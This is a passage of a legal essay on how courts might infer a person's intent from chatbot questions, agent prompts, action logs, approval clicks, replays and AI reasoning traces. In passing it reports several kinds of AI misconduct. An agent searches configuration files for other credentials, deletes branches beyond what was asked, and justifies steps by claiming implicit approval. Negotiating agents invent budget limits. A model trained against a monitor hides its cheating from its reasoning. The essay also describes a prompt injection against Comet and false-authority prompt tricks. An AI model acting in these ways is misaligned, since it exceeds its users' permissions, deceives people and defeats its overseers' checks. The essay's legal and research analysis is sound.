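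In September 2025, Ja-Zion Robertson, an 18-year-old in Virginia, received a 25-year sentence for first-degree murder. Malkin (2026) reports in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* that Robertson had asked Snapchat's chatbot, "What if I shot them if they step on my property with hostile intent?" His question is much weaker evidence of intent than Schaefer's confession. It shows that Robertson had thought about shooting somebody, which could help prove premeditation, but it is also a question about self-defence that a frightened person might ask.

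What Hisham Abugharbieh's questions to ChatGPT suggest about his intent depends partly on when he asked them. Two graduate students at the University of South Florida disappeared in April 2026, and prosecutors charged Abugharbieh, who lived near one of them, with both murders. According to court documents, he asked ChatGPT what would happen if somebody were left in a dumpster inside a garbage bag. When the chatbot answered that this sounded dangerous, he asked, "How will they find out?" ForkLog's *Law Enforcement Utilises ChatGPT Conversations in Murder Charges* also lists questions about whether neighbours can hear a gunshot and how to change a car's identification number. The charges prove neither planning nor concealment, but the garbage bag question would suggest a plan if he asked it before the students disappeared and concealment if he asked it afterwards. Concealment can point to guilt,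 but it is weaker evidence that the killings were intentional.

### Curiosity, fiction and fear

Courts faced this problem long before chatbots, and it still arises with Google searches. In 2025 a Massachusetts jury convicted Brian Walshe of murdering his wife after seeing his searches, including one for ways to dispose of a dead body. Walshe had already admitted disposing of her body, but his lawyers said he had found her dead and panicked. A murderer and a panicking husband might both make that search, so the jury needed other evidence to decide which he was.

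How much a message proves depends on how much more likely a guilty person is to write it than an innocent one. Malkin says 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them asked in a week how people dispose of bodies, that would be 9,000 people. Nearly all would be crime novel readers, worried relatives or curious people, so the question would be almost useless for finding murderers.

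A strange question becomes more useful as evidence once other evidence points to the person who asked it. Suppose a guilty person is 20 times as likely to ask the question as an innocent person in the same position. If the other evidence makes guilt and innocence equally likely, the question raises the odds of guilt to 20 to 1. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 1,000,000, the question raises them only to 1 to 50,000. These invented figures show why a strange question from the last person to see a victim can matter much more than the same question from a stranger.

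Prosecutors can also choose from a very large number of messages. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary for a year will probably write a few things that look terrible in a courtroom. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot replies, and Malkin notes that it may affirm a user's obsessions and build on them. Reading a message fairly therefore requires the surrounding conversation. In U.S. federal trials, when one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side have the rest introduced if fairness requires it.

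Fiction is even harder to judge, because a detailed fantasy can resemble a detailed plan. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted online with strangers about kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap in 2013, but the trial judge overturned the conviction, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. Prosecutors conceded that many of the chats were fantasy but could not explain how the supposedly real ones differed. The dates set for the kidnappings had also passed without anyone doing anything.

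A user who tells a chatbot "it's for a novel" may be a novelist telling the truth, or may be using a well-known trick to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. It would help the defence if the user had an unfinished manuscript on the same laptop, and the prosecution if the user dropped the fictional framing as soon as the answer arrived.

People may also write the same words out of fear. They ask whether they will go to jail because they have committed a crime, think they may have, or want to avoid committing one. They ask chatbots partly because a lawyer costs money, although a conversation with a chatbot does not ordinarily have the same legal protection as one with a lawyer.

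### When the program was the evidence

Instructions to an agent have closer precedents in cases about ordinary software. In *United States v. Coscia*, the crime depended almost entirely on the trader's intent. Michael Coscia traded commodity futures with programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. The large orders moved the price in favour of the small ones. Traders lawfully cancel orders all the time, but federal law forbids "spoofing", placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it.

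Jeremiah Park, the programmer Coscia hired to build the programs, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled those orders after a very short time, as soon as any part of one was filled, or when the small orders had gone through. A trader who wanted the large orders filled would have no reason to cancel them as soon as they began to fill. On the Chicago exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders resulted in trades, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in 2017.

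Coscia's request to Park was much like a prompt. He described the behaviour he wanted in ordinary language, and Park worked out the code. The user of an AI agent has no programmer who can testify about what the user meant. But the system may have stored the user's exact words, in which case the court need not rely on anyone's memory of a conversation.

The person who builds a program may not share its user's purpose. In 2019 prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, a trader who admitted spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury deadlocked on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case. A company that sells a general-purpose agent is further removed from its users' plans than Thakkar was from Sarao's.

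*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore civil case, addressed whose knowledge counts when programs act without anyone watching. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange let B2C2's program sell ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it.

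No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had set a very high fallback price for when the program could not find enough orders in the market. He had not expected that price to apply to buyers who were making a mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have made of the trades, and thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

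Under the majority's approach, a court would ask what the price-list owner knew or expected from the time she configured the agent until it logged in. This helps her if she never thought about passwords. Lord Mance's approach would hurt her, but using it in a criminal case would come close to convicting her for negligence. *Quoine* also may not extend to AI agents. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result, and the trial judge expressly left open how to treat artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

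The design of a system can reveal its purpose without identifying everyone who shared that purpose, as with Volkswagen's "defeat device". Software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It turned on the full pollution controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the American limit.

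A car does not need to recognise a government test to drive well, so it is difficult to think of an innocent purpose for this function. Engineers made a more incriminating edit after some cars developed hardware failures around 2012. They suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, so they made the software better at detecting tests. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, and an engineer and a manager went to prison in the United States. The software was much weaker evidence against senior executives. Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive until 2015, denied having known about it, and the code could not show whether he did.

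An agent's prompt could contain something similar. If a deployer writes, "Ask permission before using a login when an auditor is watching; otherwise go ahead", the condition is strong evidence that the deployer knows auditors would object. But the comparison is limited, because ordinary code does what it specifies, while a prompt only makes some behaviour more or less likely. Coscia's programs cancelled orders because he had asked for exactly that, but an agent told to "be persistent" may log in with a stolen password that its user never asked it to use.

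### Reading an agent's configuration

An agent's configuration includes its standing instructions, the tools and accounts it can use, and the settings that determine when it must ask permission. A court should find out which of these the person chose before drawing any conclusion from them. A default setting reflects the seller's choices, and a user may not know it exists. Changing a default takes some action, and people usually have a reason for doing it.

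An explicit order is the clearest evidence of what a person wanted. If a business owner tells an agent to "log in as this customer and download the prices" from a rival, there is little doubt that she wanted it to log in, though she may have believed the rival allowed it. Security companies order agents to do far more alarming things, such as break into a bank's network, but they have the bank's written permission, so the important document in their case is the contract with the bank.

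*Tools and credentials* can show what methods a person expected the agent to use. If the owner had uploaded a file of leaked passwords for the price-list task, nobody would believe that she expected the agent to look only for a public brochure. Giving it a web browser would show nothing about her intent. A password manager is harder to interpret, because she may have connected it months earlier so that the agent could pay bills, and forgotten that it also held a customer's login from a joint project.

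People often give agents more access than a task needs because it saves time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting with "dangerously skip permissions" in its name. Programmers use it because they are tired of approving harmless commands one by one, and some of them confine the agent to an isolated computer first. A prosecutor could quote the setting's name to a jury, but it is better evidence that the user had notice of some risk than that they wanted any particular harm.

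An omission from an agent's configuration can also be evidence of intent. Perplexity declined to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise its shopping agent. Amazon could call that concealment, while Perplexity's position was that websites should treat a user's agent like the user. Either motive could produce the same code, so a court would want to see what Perplexity's staff wrote to each other when they made the decision.

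A prohibition can be evidence for or against the deployer who wrote it. If a deployer tells its agent never to use credentials that it finds online, that precaution is good evidence that the deployer did not want such logins. It also shows that the deployer knew agents might attempt them, and awareness of a risk is one part of recklessness. The precaution should still normally count in the deployer's favour, because it would be perverse to punish people for writing sensible rules, and a risk is easier to justify when someone has tried to reduce it. A general order to obey the law deserves less weight if the same prompt sets a target that the deployer knows nobody can meet lawfully.

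The absence of a prohibition proves very little, because nobody can list every crime an agent should avoid. Removing one can prove more. If the owner deleted the line about credentials just before sending the agent to the rival's portal, she must at least have noticed it. She may still have had an innocent reason, such as replacing the whole prompt with a newer version or stopping the agent from refusing to use her own passwords. A prosecutor would need to show that she cared about that line in particular.

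A user who pushes back after an agent refuses may have learned something from the refusal. If the price-list agent replies, "The prices are behind a customer login, and I don't have permission to use one," and the owner answers, "Do it anyway," she can no longer say that she didn't think of that method. But models also refuse harmless requests, so users get used to arguing with them, and someone who has seen three mistaken refusals that week may not read the fourth carefully.

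The content of the reply helps separate these cases. "We are a customer; here is our account number" answers the objection, and investigators can check whether it is true. If the owner falsely writes that the customer has authorised her, the lie is evidence that she knew the truth would not work, much as the mother's lie about the medicine was in *Michael*. Even this lie could have an innocent explanation, because people share prompts containing false claims of authority as general-purpose tricks for making models less likely to refuse. That explanation is less convincing if the owner wrote the lie herself and tailored it to the rival.

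Edits made after a warning can be the most informative, because they show how someone behaved once they knew about a problem. Suppose the rival complains to the agent's seller about a stolen login. If the seller adds a rule against such logins, that suggests it doesn't want another. If it tells the agent to leave logins out of its reports, the obvious inference is that it wants to hide them. If it changes nothing, it can less easily claim that later logins were a surprise, although the complaint may have gone to a support inbox that nobody responsible for the prompt read.

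If an edit made after the harm improves safety, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using it to prove that the defendant was negligent or otherwise culpable before the edit. Without this rule, companies would have a reason not to fix dangers. The rule does not protect an edit that only hides the danger. A court may also admit a real improvement for another purpose, such as showing that the company controlled the agent if the company denies it.

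The effect of editing a prompt may also differ from what the editor intended. A seller might add "respect website rules" and find that the agent breaks more of them, or delete a sentence that never had any influence. Experts could measure an edit's effect by running the agent many times with each version of the prompt and comparing how often it logs in. To show that the editor intended that effect, prosecutors would also need evidence that the editor had seen similar results or had some other reason to expect them.

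### Whose words were they?

All these inferences assume that the defendant wrote the instruction or at least knew what it contained, but often neither is true. People copy system prompts from colleagues and websites, install ready-made instruction files, or ask a model to write the prompt for them. Hundreds of businesses may have copied a sentence such as "Never accept failure; use any available route" before it reached the defendant's agent.

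In a contract dispute, a person who signs a standard form without reading it may be bound by its terms. Criminal liability normally depends on what the person actually knew or wanted, and an unread template is poor evidence of either. Investigators can compare the defendant's version with the original template. If the defendant left 2,000 words untouched and added one sentence about customers' passwords, that sentence deserves nearly all the attention. If the defendant praised the template to a colleague because it "gets past logins", the template's own wording also becomes evidence of what the defendant knew and wanted.

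If the owner and her sales manager share a login, the prompt alone may not show which of them wrote it. The time it arrived, the device it came from and messages between the two may show who did. Developers have proposed having users digitally sign their authorisations. A signature would help identify the sender but would not show whether the sender had read the text.

Deployers and users may also give conflicting instructions. Developers generally train their models to put the deployer's instructions ahead of the user's. If the seller forbids outside logins and the owner orders one, a login means either that the model failed to follow the seller's instructions or that the owner persuaded it to disregard them. If instead the owner asks for prices "from public sources" and the seller has told the agent in a hidden prompt to "use every route available and never come back empty-handed", a login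 reflects the seller's wording more than hers, and she could show the jury that her order excluded it.

Neither person can simply blame the other. The seller may have encouraged break-ins without knowing about this rival, while the owner may have chosen that seller because other customers had told her how its agents got results. A court would have to examine each person's knowledge separately, and should not combine the seller's knowledge of the method with the owner's choice of target to construct a guilty mind that neither had.

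Outsiders can also plant instructions for an agent, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this on Perplexity's Comet browser by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet only to summarise the page, the agent followed the hidden text, obtained the user's email address and a one-time passcode, and posted both in a reply for the attacker to read.

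A defendant might therefore claim that a stranger's text caused the agent's crime. Two defendants in England made a similar argument in 2003. Prosecutors accused Julian Green of possessing indecent images of children. An expert found that his computer contained 11 Trojan horses, programs that appear harmless but can let outsiders control a machine, and the court acquitted him. Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the port of Houston, also blamed a Trojan horse. Investigators found no trace of one, but Caffrey said it could have deleted itself, and the jury acquitted him too.

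A claim of prompt injection may be easier to check than Caffrey's story. The agent has to read the planted text before it can follow it, so a complete log should contain the page and show what the agent did next. If a complete log contains no such text, the claim is weak. If the seller stored only a summary of each page, the defence has an argument closer to Caffrey's, and the prosecution still has to make the jury sure that the instruction did not come from a stranger.

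Even if the page contained text telling the agent to log in, the agent might have logged in without it. It also matters who stood to gain from the instruction. An instruction to send the owner's passwords to an unknown address probably came from a thief. But a stranger would have little reason to write an instruction to fetch the exact price list the owner wanted, using the exact password she needed. The owner might have written it herself, or known it was there when she sent the agent to the page.

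### Back to the price list

On the original facts, the owner wrote both sentences herself. They prove that she wanted her rival's prices and expected the agent to choose the method. She did not give it a password, remove a prohibition or override a refusal. Her click allowed access to outside websites in general. The only suspicious phrase is "I don't need to know how", and busy managers use it to mean they don't want a long report. Whether people also choose such phrases to avoid blame is a question for experiments. The prompt alone would probably not satisfy a jury that she intended or knew of an unauthorised login.

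Now suppose that the evening before, she asked a chatbot, "Is it illegal to use someone else's password to look at a competitor's prices?" and learned that it probably was. By itself this is a responsible question. Many people would ask it, read the answer and give up the idea. But the next morning she told the agent to get the same prices and said she didn't need to know how. Having asked the question, she can't easily claim that using someone else's password never occurred to her, and her instruction shows that she still wanted the prices. She may still have hoped the agent would find a lawful source.

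If she had instead written, "Get me our rival's price list by Friday, but don't use anybody's login", the same question would help her, because it would explain why she added the prohibition. A prosecutor would then need evidence that she did not mean it, such as a later message telling the agent to ignore it.

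## What the action log shows about the person

An action log mostly records what the software did. To learn what the owner in the price-list case was thinking, an investigator has to find the few moments when she interacted with the agent. She wrote the task, answered a request and opened the result, and she may have watched some of the steps in between. Each time, she could learn something, and her reaction may show what she already knew.

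### Building the timeline

*Agentic AI as Evidence* (Riper, 2026) lists questions for fraud investigators to ask about an agent, including who configured its authority, what data it could reach at the time, whether its prompts changed along the way, and what humans approved. No single record contains all the answers. The seller has the system prompt, the agent's log has the tool calls, and the owner's laptop may show when she opened a message. The investigator puts these records in chronological order and marks what the person could see at each step.

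In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not alert the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, until 0.2 seconds before. The detection is therefore no evidence of what Vasquez knew. To establish that, investigators relied on a camera inside the car, which showed her looking down, and on records from the streaming service playing a television programme on her phone. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged Vasquez instead. She pleaded guilty to endangerment.

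Suppose that the records in the price-list case produce the following timeline. The final row is a new fact.

| Thursday | What happened | What the owner could see |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | She sends her two sentences | Her own words |
| 09:03 | The agent asks to use outside websites, and she clicks yes two seconds later | A question that names neither the portal nor a password |
| 09:20 | The model writes that leaked passwords might work | Nothing, unless she opened the panel that displays its reasoning |
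| 09:34 | The agent logs in and downloads the list | A progress line reading "Collecting prices" |
| 09:41 | The final report arrives | Nothing yet, because she is in a meeting |
| 14:15 | She opens the report | The list, and a line calling it current |
| 14:50 | She writes, "Before this goes to sales, take out anything that shows where it came from" | Her own words |

If the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it, the owner had no notice of the login when it happened. The case would be different if the progress line had read "Logging in with a customer's password", although she might still have had another window open and not seen the line. A reply that mentions a line on a screen is the best proof that someone read it.

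The absence of an interruption proves little, because many people leave agents alone. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience. An interruption at another point can show more. If the owner stopped the agent from spending $40 on a market report at 09:33, she was watching it one minute before the login and knew how to stop it.

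Corrections show what a person would not accept. Suppose the agent had first returned the rival's public brochure and the owner had replied, "No, the prices their customers see." She would have rejected a lawful source and asked for something she knew outsiders could not see. Similarly, if the agent reports that the prices need a customer login and she sends the same instruction again, that is much like answering a refusal with "Do it anyway", although she may have hoped for a lawful way in.

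Her use of the list is usually weaker evidence than it looks of what she knew about its source. If she undercut the rival on 200 products that afternoon, she plainly read the list and wanted it, but an owner who believed it came from a trade magazine would have done the same. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation if she told her accountant to record a payment to a market-research firm that did not exist.

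### What a click proves

An approval in the log is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because people approve nearly everything the agent asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

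An experiment that Anthropic reported in August is better evidence of carelessness. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these requests, but most testers still approved a dangerous command that was shown on their screen.

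Even if the request said "Log in with this customer's password?", the owner's click would not prove that she had read it. An investigator should count how many requests she had already answered that day and check how long this one stayed on her screen. Her click is poor evidence of a decision if it came after two seconds and followed 60 others, but much better evidence if she took a minute and opened the link to the portal in that time.

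People pay more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they must at least have looked at it. An owner's approval of a plan whose third step was "try leaked customer passwords" would be much stronger evidence of intent than a click on a permission request.

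Approvals given in advance are weaker evidence of intent. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had either turned off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Someone who did this in March to avoid being asked about file names was not expressing a view about a login in June.

Logs will also contain fewer human approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used an automated check by default, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When the check blocks something, the agent usually looks for another route or asks the user. An answer to one of these rarer questions may deserve more weight than a click on the sixtieth routine request. The check is designed never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave the automated mode or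 run the command personally. A user who does so a minute after a block has probably understood what the agent wanted to do. Working without checks is too common to prove that understanding, since a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

### Knowing before and approving afterwards

The owner's message at 14:50 came more than five hours after the login. It may show that she had expected a break-in all along, or that she discovered one after lunch and panicked. The computer-misuse offences depend on her state of mind when she set the agent to work, so the prosecution has to rule out the second explanation.

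The civil law of agency is less strict about timing. A person who learns what an agent did on her behalf and accepts it can be bound as if she had authorised it from the start. Lawyers call this ratification, and it generally requires her to have known the important facts when she accepted. Mukherjee and Chang point out that software cannot be an agent in this legal sense, because the relationship requires agreement between two legal persons. A court would therefore have to extend ratification to software by analogy, and it might well do so against an owner who had read about the login and kept the list.

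In criminal law, an owner who learns at 14:15 of a break-in at 09:34 does not become guilty of it by being delighted. Her reaction is still evidence, because people who have had an unwelcome surprise tend to ask questions, complain to the seller or call a lawyer. If she does none of these things and writes "Perfect, same again next month", a jury may infer that she was not surprised.

The owner's later actions can also be a separate wrong. For example, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act can make a person liable for using a trade secret that she knows or has reason to know was obtained by improper means. If the price list qualifies as a trade secret, the rival could sue over the owner's use of it on Thursday afternoon without proving what she expected that morning.

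To separate the two states of mind, an investigator needs to know what she could have learned in between. The final report did not mention the login. If the detailed record of steps shows no sign that she opened it before 14:50, and nobody called her about a break-in, it is hard to see how she discovered the problem that day. Her wish to hide the source then suggests that she knew or suspected something earlier. If she opened the detailed record at 14:20, she could have written the same message just after a shock.

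### Weighing the evidence together

The arithmetic below combines these pieces of evidence to estimate the odds that the owner knew, when she sent the task, that the agent would use somebody else's login. As with a strange question to a chatbot, each item of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the item is if she knew than if she did not. All the numbers are invented except 0.93, the approval rate that Anthropic reported in March.

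The example starts with odds of 1 to 4 that she knew, based on everything except the items in the table. It assumes that an owner who knew would be three times as likely as one who didn't to write "I don't need to know how", and 20 times as likely to ask the agent to hide the source. It also assumes that an owner who knew would click yes 98 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for one who didn't.

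| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that she knew | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| "I don't need to know how" | 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| Approval click | 0.98 / 0.93 = 1.05 | 0.79 to 1 | 44% |
| Request to hide the source | 20 | 15.8 to 1 | 94% |

The click hardly changes the probability that the owner knew. Even if every owner who knew would have clicked yes, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by 0.93, or about 1.08. A refusal would have been far more informative because refusals are rare. On the same figures, the ratio for a refusal is 0.02 divided by 0.07, which would have reduced the probability from 43 per cent to 18 per cent. The 93 per cent comes from programmers approving all kinds of commands, and small-business owners may behave differently. But the click would matter only if ordinary people often refused such requests.

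The final probability depends almost entirely on the request to hide the source. Using a ratio of 20 assumes that an owner who did not know in the morning would rarely make that request in the afternoon. That is plausible if she could not have learned about the login in between. But if she had opened the detailed record at 14:20, she might well have panicked and written the same words even if she was innocent. With a ratio of 2 instead of 20, the final probability is 61 per cent.

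Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the items are independent among owners who knew and among owners who didn't. They may not be, because some managers are secretive about everything. They never want to hear how staff got something and never tell the sales team where it came from, so the two remarks partly reflect the same habit. If unknowing owners who write the first remark are twice as likely as other unknowing owners to make the second request, the ratio for that request falls from 20 to 10 and the probability falls from 94 per cent to 89.

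A prosecutor made this mistake in *People v. Collins*. He multiplied made-up frequencies for six features of a couple seen near a robbery, counting the man's beard and moustache separately, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because nobody had shown that the features were independent. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors to combine ordinary evidence by formula. A lawyer can still use the exercise privately to find out which piece of evidence the case depends on, which here is one sentence typed at 14:50.

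### Running the same instruction again

Investigators may be able to rerun an agent's task under the original conditions, which they can't do with a human employee. They give the same version of the model the same system prompt, user prompt and tools, put it in a copy of the original environment and see what it does. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one run proves very little, but a hundred can show how often the instruction leads to a break-in.

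An agent that never logs in during 100 runs might still do so in a later run. If its true login rate were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing no logins in 100 runs would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate near 3 per cent. If the agent logs in during 30 of the 100 runs, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is roughly 22 to 40 per cent.

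A result of 30 in 100 would show that a break-in was foreseeable, in the sense that anyone who had run the test would have expected one fairly often. But the owner did not run the test. She sent one instruction once, and on Thursday morning she did not have the other 99 outcomes. The result would be direct evidence of her state of mind only if she had seen something like it, for example in her own earlier runs or in test results from the seller.

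Even if the owner had read the results, that would not be enough for every offence. A risk of 22 to 40 per cent is far below the "virtually certain" standard of English law or the "practically certain" standard of the *Model Penal Code*. Going ahead despite that risk might be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for the computer-misuse offences.

Replays can be more useful for testing other explanations. If the agent broke in on Thursday but never does so in 100 replays, either something rare happened or the replays lack something that was there on the day, perhaps a web page with instructions planted by a stranger or another message from the owner. Investigators can also replay the task without the phrase "I don't need to know how". If the agent breaks in just as often, the phrase did not cause the login, although it may still be evidence of what she hoped for.

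An exact replay may be impossible by the time of a trial. Developers retire models, sometimes within two years of releasing them, and may change the software around a model without changing its name. A newer model may be more careful or more resourceful, so its results are weak evidence of how the old one would have behaved. The customer will also have changed the password, the leaked credentials may have disappeared from the web, and a search may return different pages. Investigators cannot test the agent on the rival's real portal without permission, because that could be another offence, so they need to build an imitation. If they leave out the page that prompted the agent's action, the agent will rarely repeat it, and the test won't show how likely the action was under the original conditions.

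### What the agent wrote about its user

Before logging in, the price-list agent noted that leaked passwords might work. Suppose the note continued, "The user said she doesn't need to know how, so she would approve of this." A prosecutor would want to read that sentence to the jury as evidence of the user's intent.

The model's account of its reasoning would be weak evidence about the owner even if it were accurate. The model had never met her and was interpreting the same two sentences that the jury has, so counting its interpretation as well as her words would count one piece of evidence twice. If the model relied on something else, such as an email in her inbox, the investigator should get the email.

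Agents also misjudge what their users want. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than their users intended. In one case adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server that the user may have wanted to keep. In another, an agent that could not log in began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic warns that an agent might justify a dangerous step by writing that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". In a log, that sentence would look like evidence of consent even though the user had not consented.

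The reasoning trace may also not reflect what determined the agent's action. In a 2025 experiment reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answer, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in the trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. One kind of hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system. Claude acknowledged using that hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. A trace that doesn't mention stolen information is therefore poor evidence that the model did not use any.

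Training can make the problem worse. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes an experiment in which researchers used one model to check another's reasoning for signs of cheating. When they trained the second model too hard against this monitor, it kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan in its reasoning. Before relying on a clean trace, a court should ask whether the developer trained the model to produce one.

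*Project Ariadne* (2026) intervened directly in an agent's reasoning. While the agent was answering a question about global warming, the experiment forced it to accept a premise denying that humans cause climate change. Its final answer barely changed, with a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1. The paper concludes that the trace was a justification added to an answer the model already had. That is a fair reading of this example, but the standard answer about climate change appears thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model hardly needs to reason about it, unlike the task of finding a way into a particular company's portal.

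The difference matters because models seem to depend more on written reasoning when a problem is hard. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that the link between reasoning and answer is stronger on problems that need more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, arguing that reasoning traces can be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts that METR's investigators have since read the traces of a large group of agents to find out how they coordinated.

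But a trace can be useful without being correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, whose title describes right answers accompanied by invalid reasoning, used artificial school-mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. A sentence about what a user would approve of can't be checked this way. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies within a model, depending on the task and the structure of the reasoning. An expert who tells a court that "this model's traces are 80 per cent faithful" would need to have measured that on tasks like the one in the case.

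Asking the agent to explain itself later is even less reliable. Riper would allow investigators to "interview" an agent, but only to find leads to logs, prompts and approvals, because its answers may contain inventions, omissions and after-the-fact justifications. A model's account of why it gave an answer may leave out reasoning that influenced the answer, as the title of *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) indicates.

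A trace can be strong evidence about a person only if she read it. If the owner had the reasoning panel open at 09:20, saw that the agent was considering leaked passwords and let it carry on, she knew of the risk from then on. The trace need not describe the model's workings accurately, because the prosecution would be relying on what she understood from reading it.

### Can the machine's goals stand in for the person's?

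Mukherjee and Chang would give the agent's behaviour a larger role. They propose that courts examine an AI system's "operational agency", meaning three observable features that can stand in for human fault. The goals the system pursues stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for care. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court would look through the software to the people who shaped it, rather than treat the software as a legal person.

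In one hypothetical case, a user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The court draws a diagram with arrows from each person or company to the software and gives each arrow a weight. The developer's arrow would be heavy if the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and made legal compliance a lower priority, its safety testers had reported that the system kept choosing to infringe, and the system's logs contained warnings about probable copyright infringement. A user who innocently asked about renewable energy would have a light arrow, especially if the design hid the ScraperBots from her. A user who had read online about CreatorBot's aggressive methods and told it to get past a competitor's access restrictions would have a heavy one.

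One could object that this attributes the machine's goals to a person who may not have shared them. We can test this objection by removing the machine's goals from the argument and checking whether the conclusion about the person still holds. For the knowing user it does, because her reading and her prompt show what she wanted, and would show it even if CreatorBot had refused. For the developer it mostly does too, because people chose the reward, wrote the safety reports and decided what to do about them.

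The log warnings are more doubtful evidence of what the developer knew. Mukherjee and Chang say that such warnings can give the developer "constructive knowledge", which means that the law treats people as knowing what they should have found out. That is often enough in the civil claims that occupy most of their article, but not for a crime that requires actual knowledge or recklessness. A warning that no employee read shows that the system detected something, as the Uber car detected Herzberg, but not that a person was aware of it.

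Mukherjee and Chang's framework also depends on how closely a system's goals follow its makers' choices. They describe those goals as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". That description is reasonable for a trading program whose reward was written down by engineers. It fits a language-model agent less well, because the agent's behaviour also comes from training that its developers only partly understand and from whatever the user typed. Mukherjee and Chang accept that some unexpected behaviour may be hard to trace to any particular design choice.

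In an experiment, Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software licence in 100 sessions, telling one to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. Nobody told either agent to lie, but the agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. A court would have been wrong to infer from these lies that the people behind the agents wanted them to lie.

Gervais and Nay are more careful on this point than their talk of "artificial intentionality" suggests. In another experiment, they told an agent to build a web server and then sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, though it sometimes gave up. (By the arithmetic used above for replays, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about 6 per cent.) They say that a court would see such persistence in a human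 as a sign of purpose, but that it does not give the machine a guilty mind. The persistence is relevant to what the people who deploy agents can be taken to know about them.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that recklessness requires actual awareness, but argue that published evidence of persistence makes it harder for deployers to deny that they were aware. The argument is persuasive for an AI company with its own testing team. But the owner of a small firm has probably never read a law article about agents building web servers, and the fact that she could have read one supports negligence at most.

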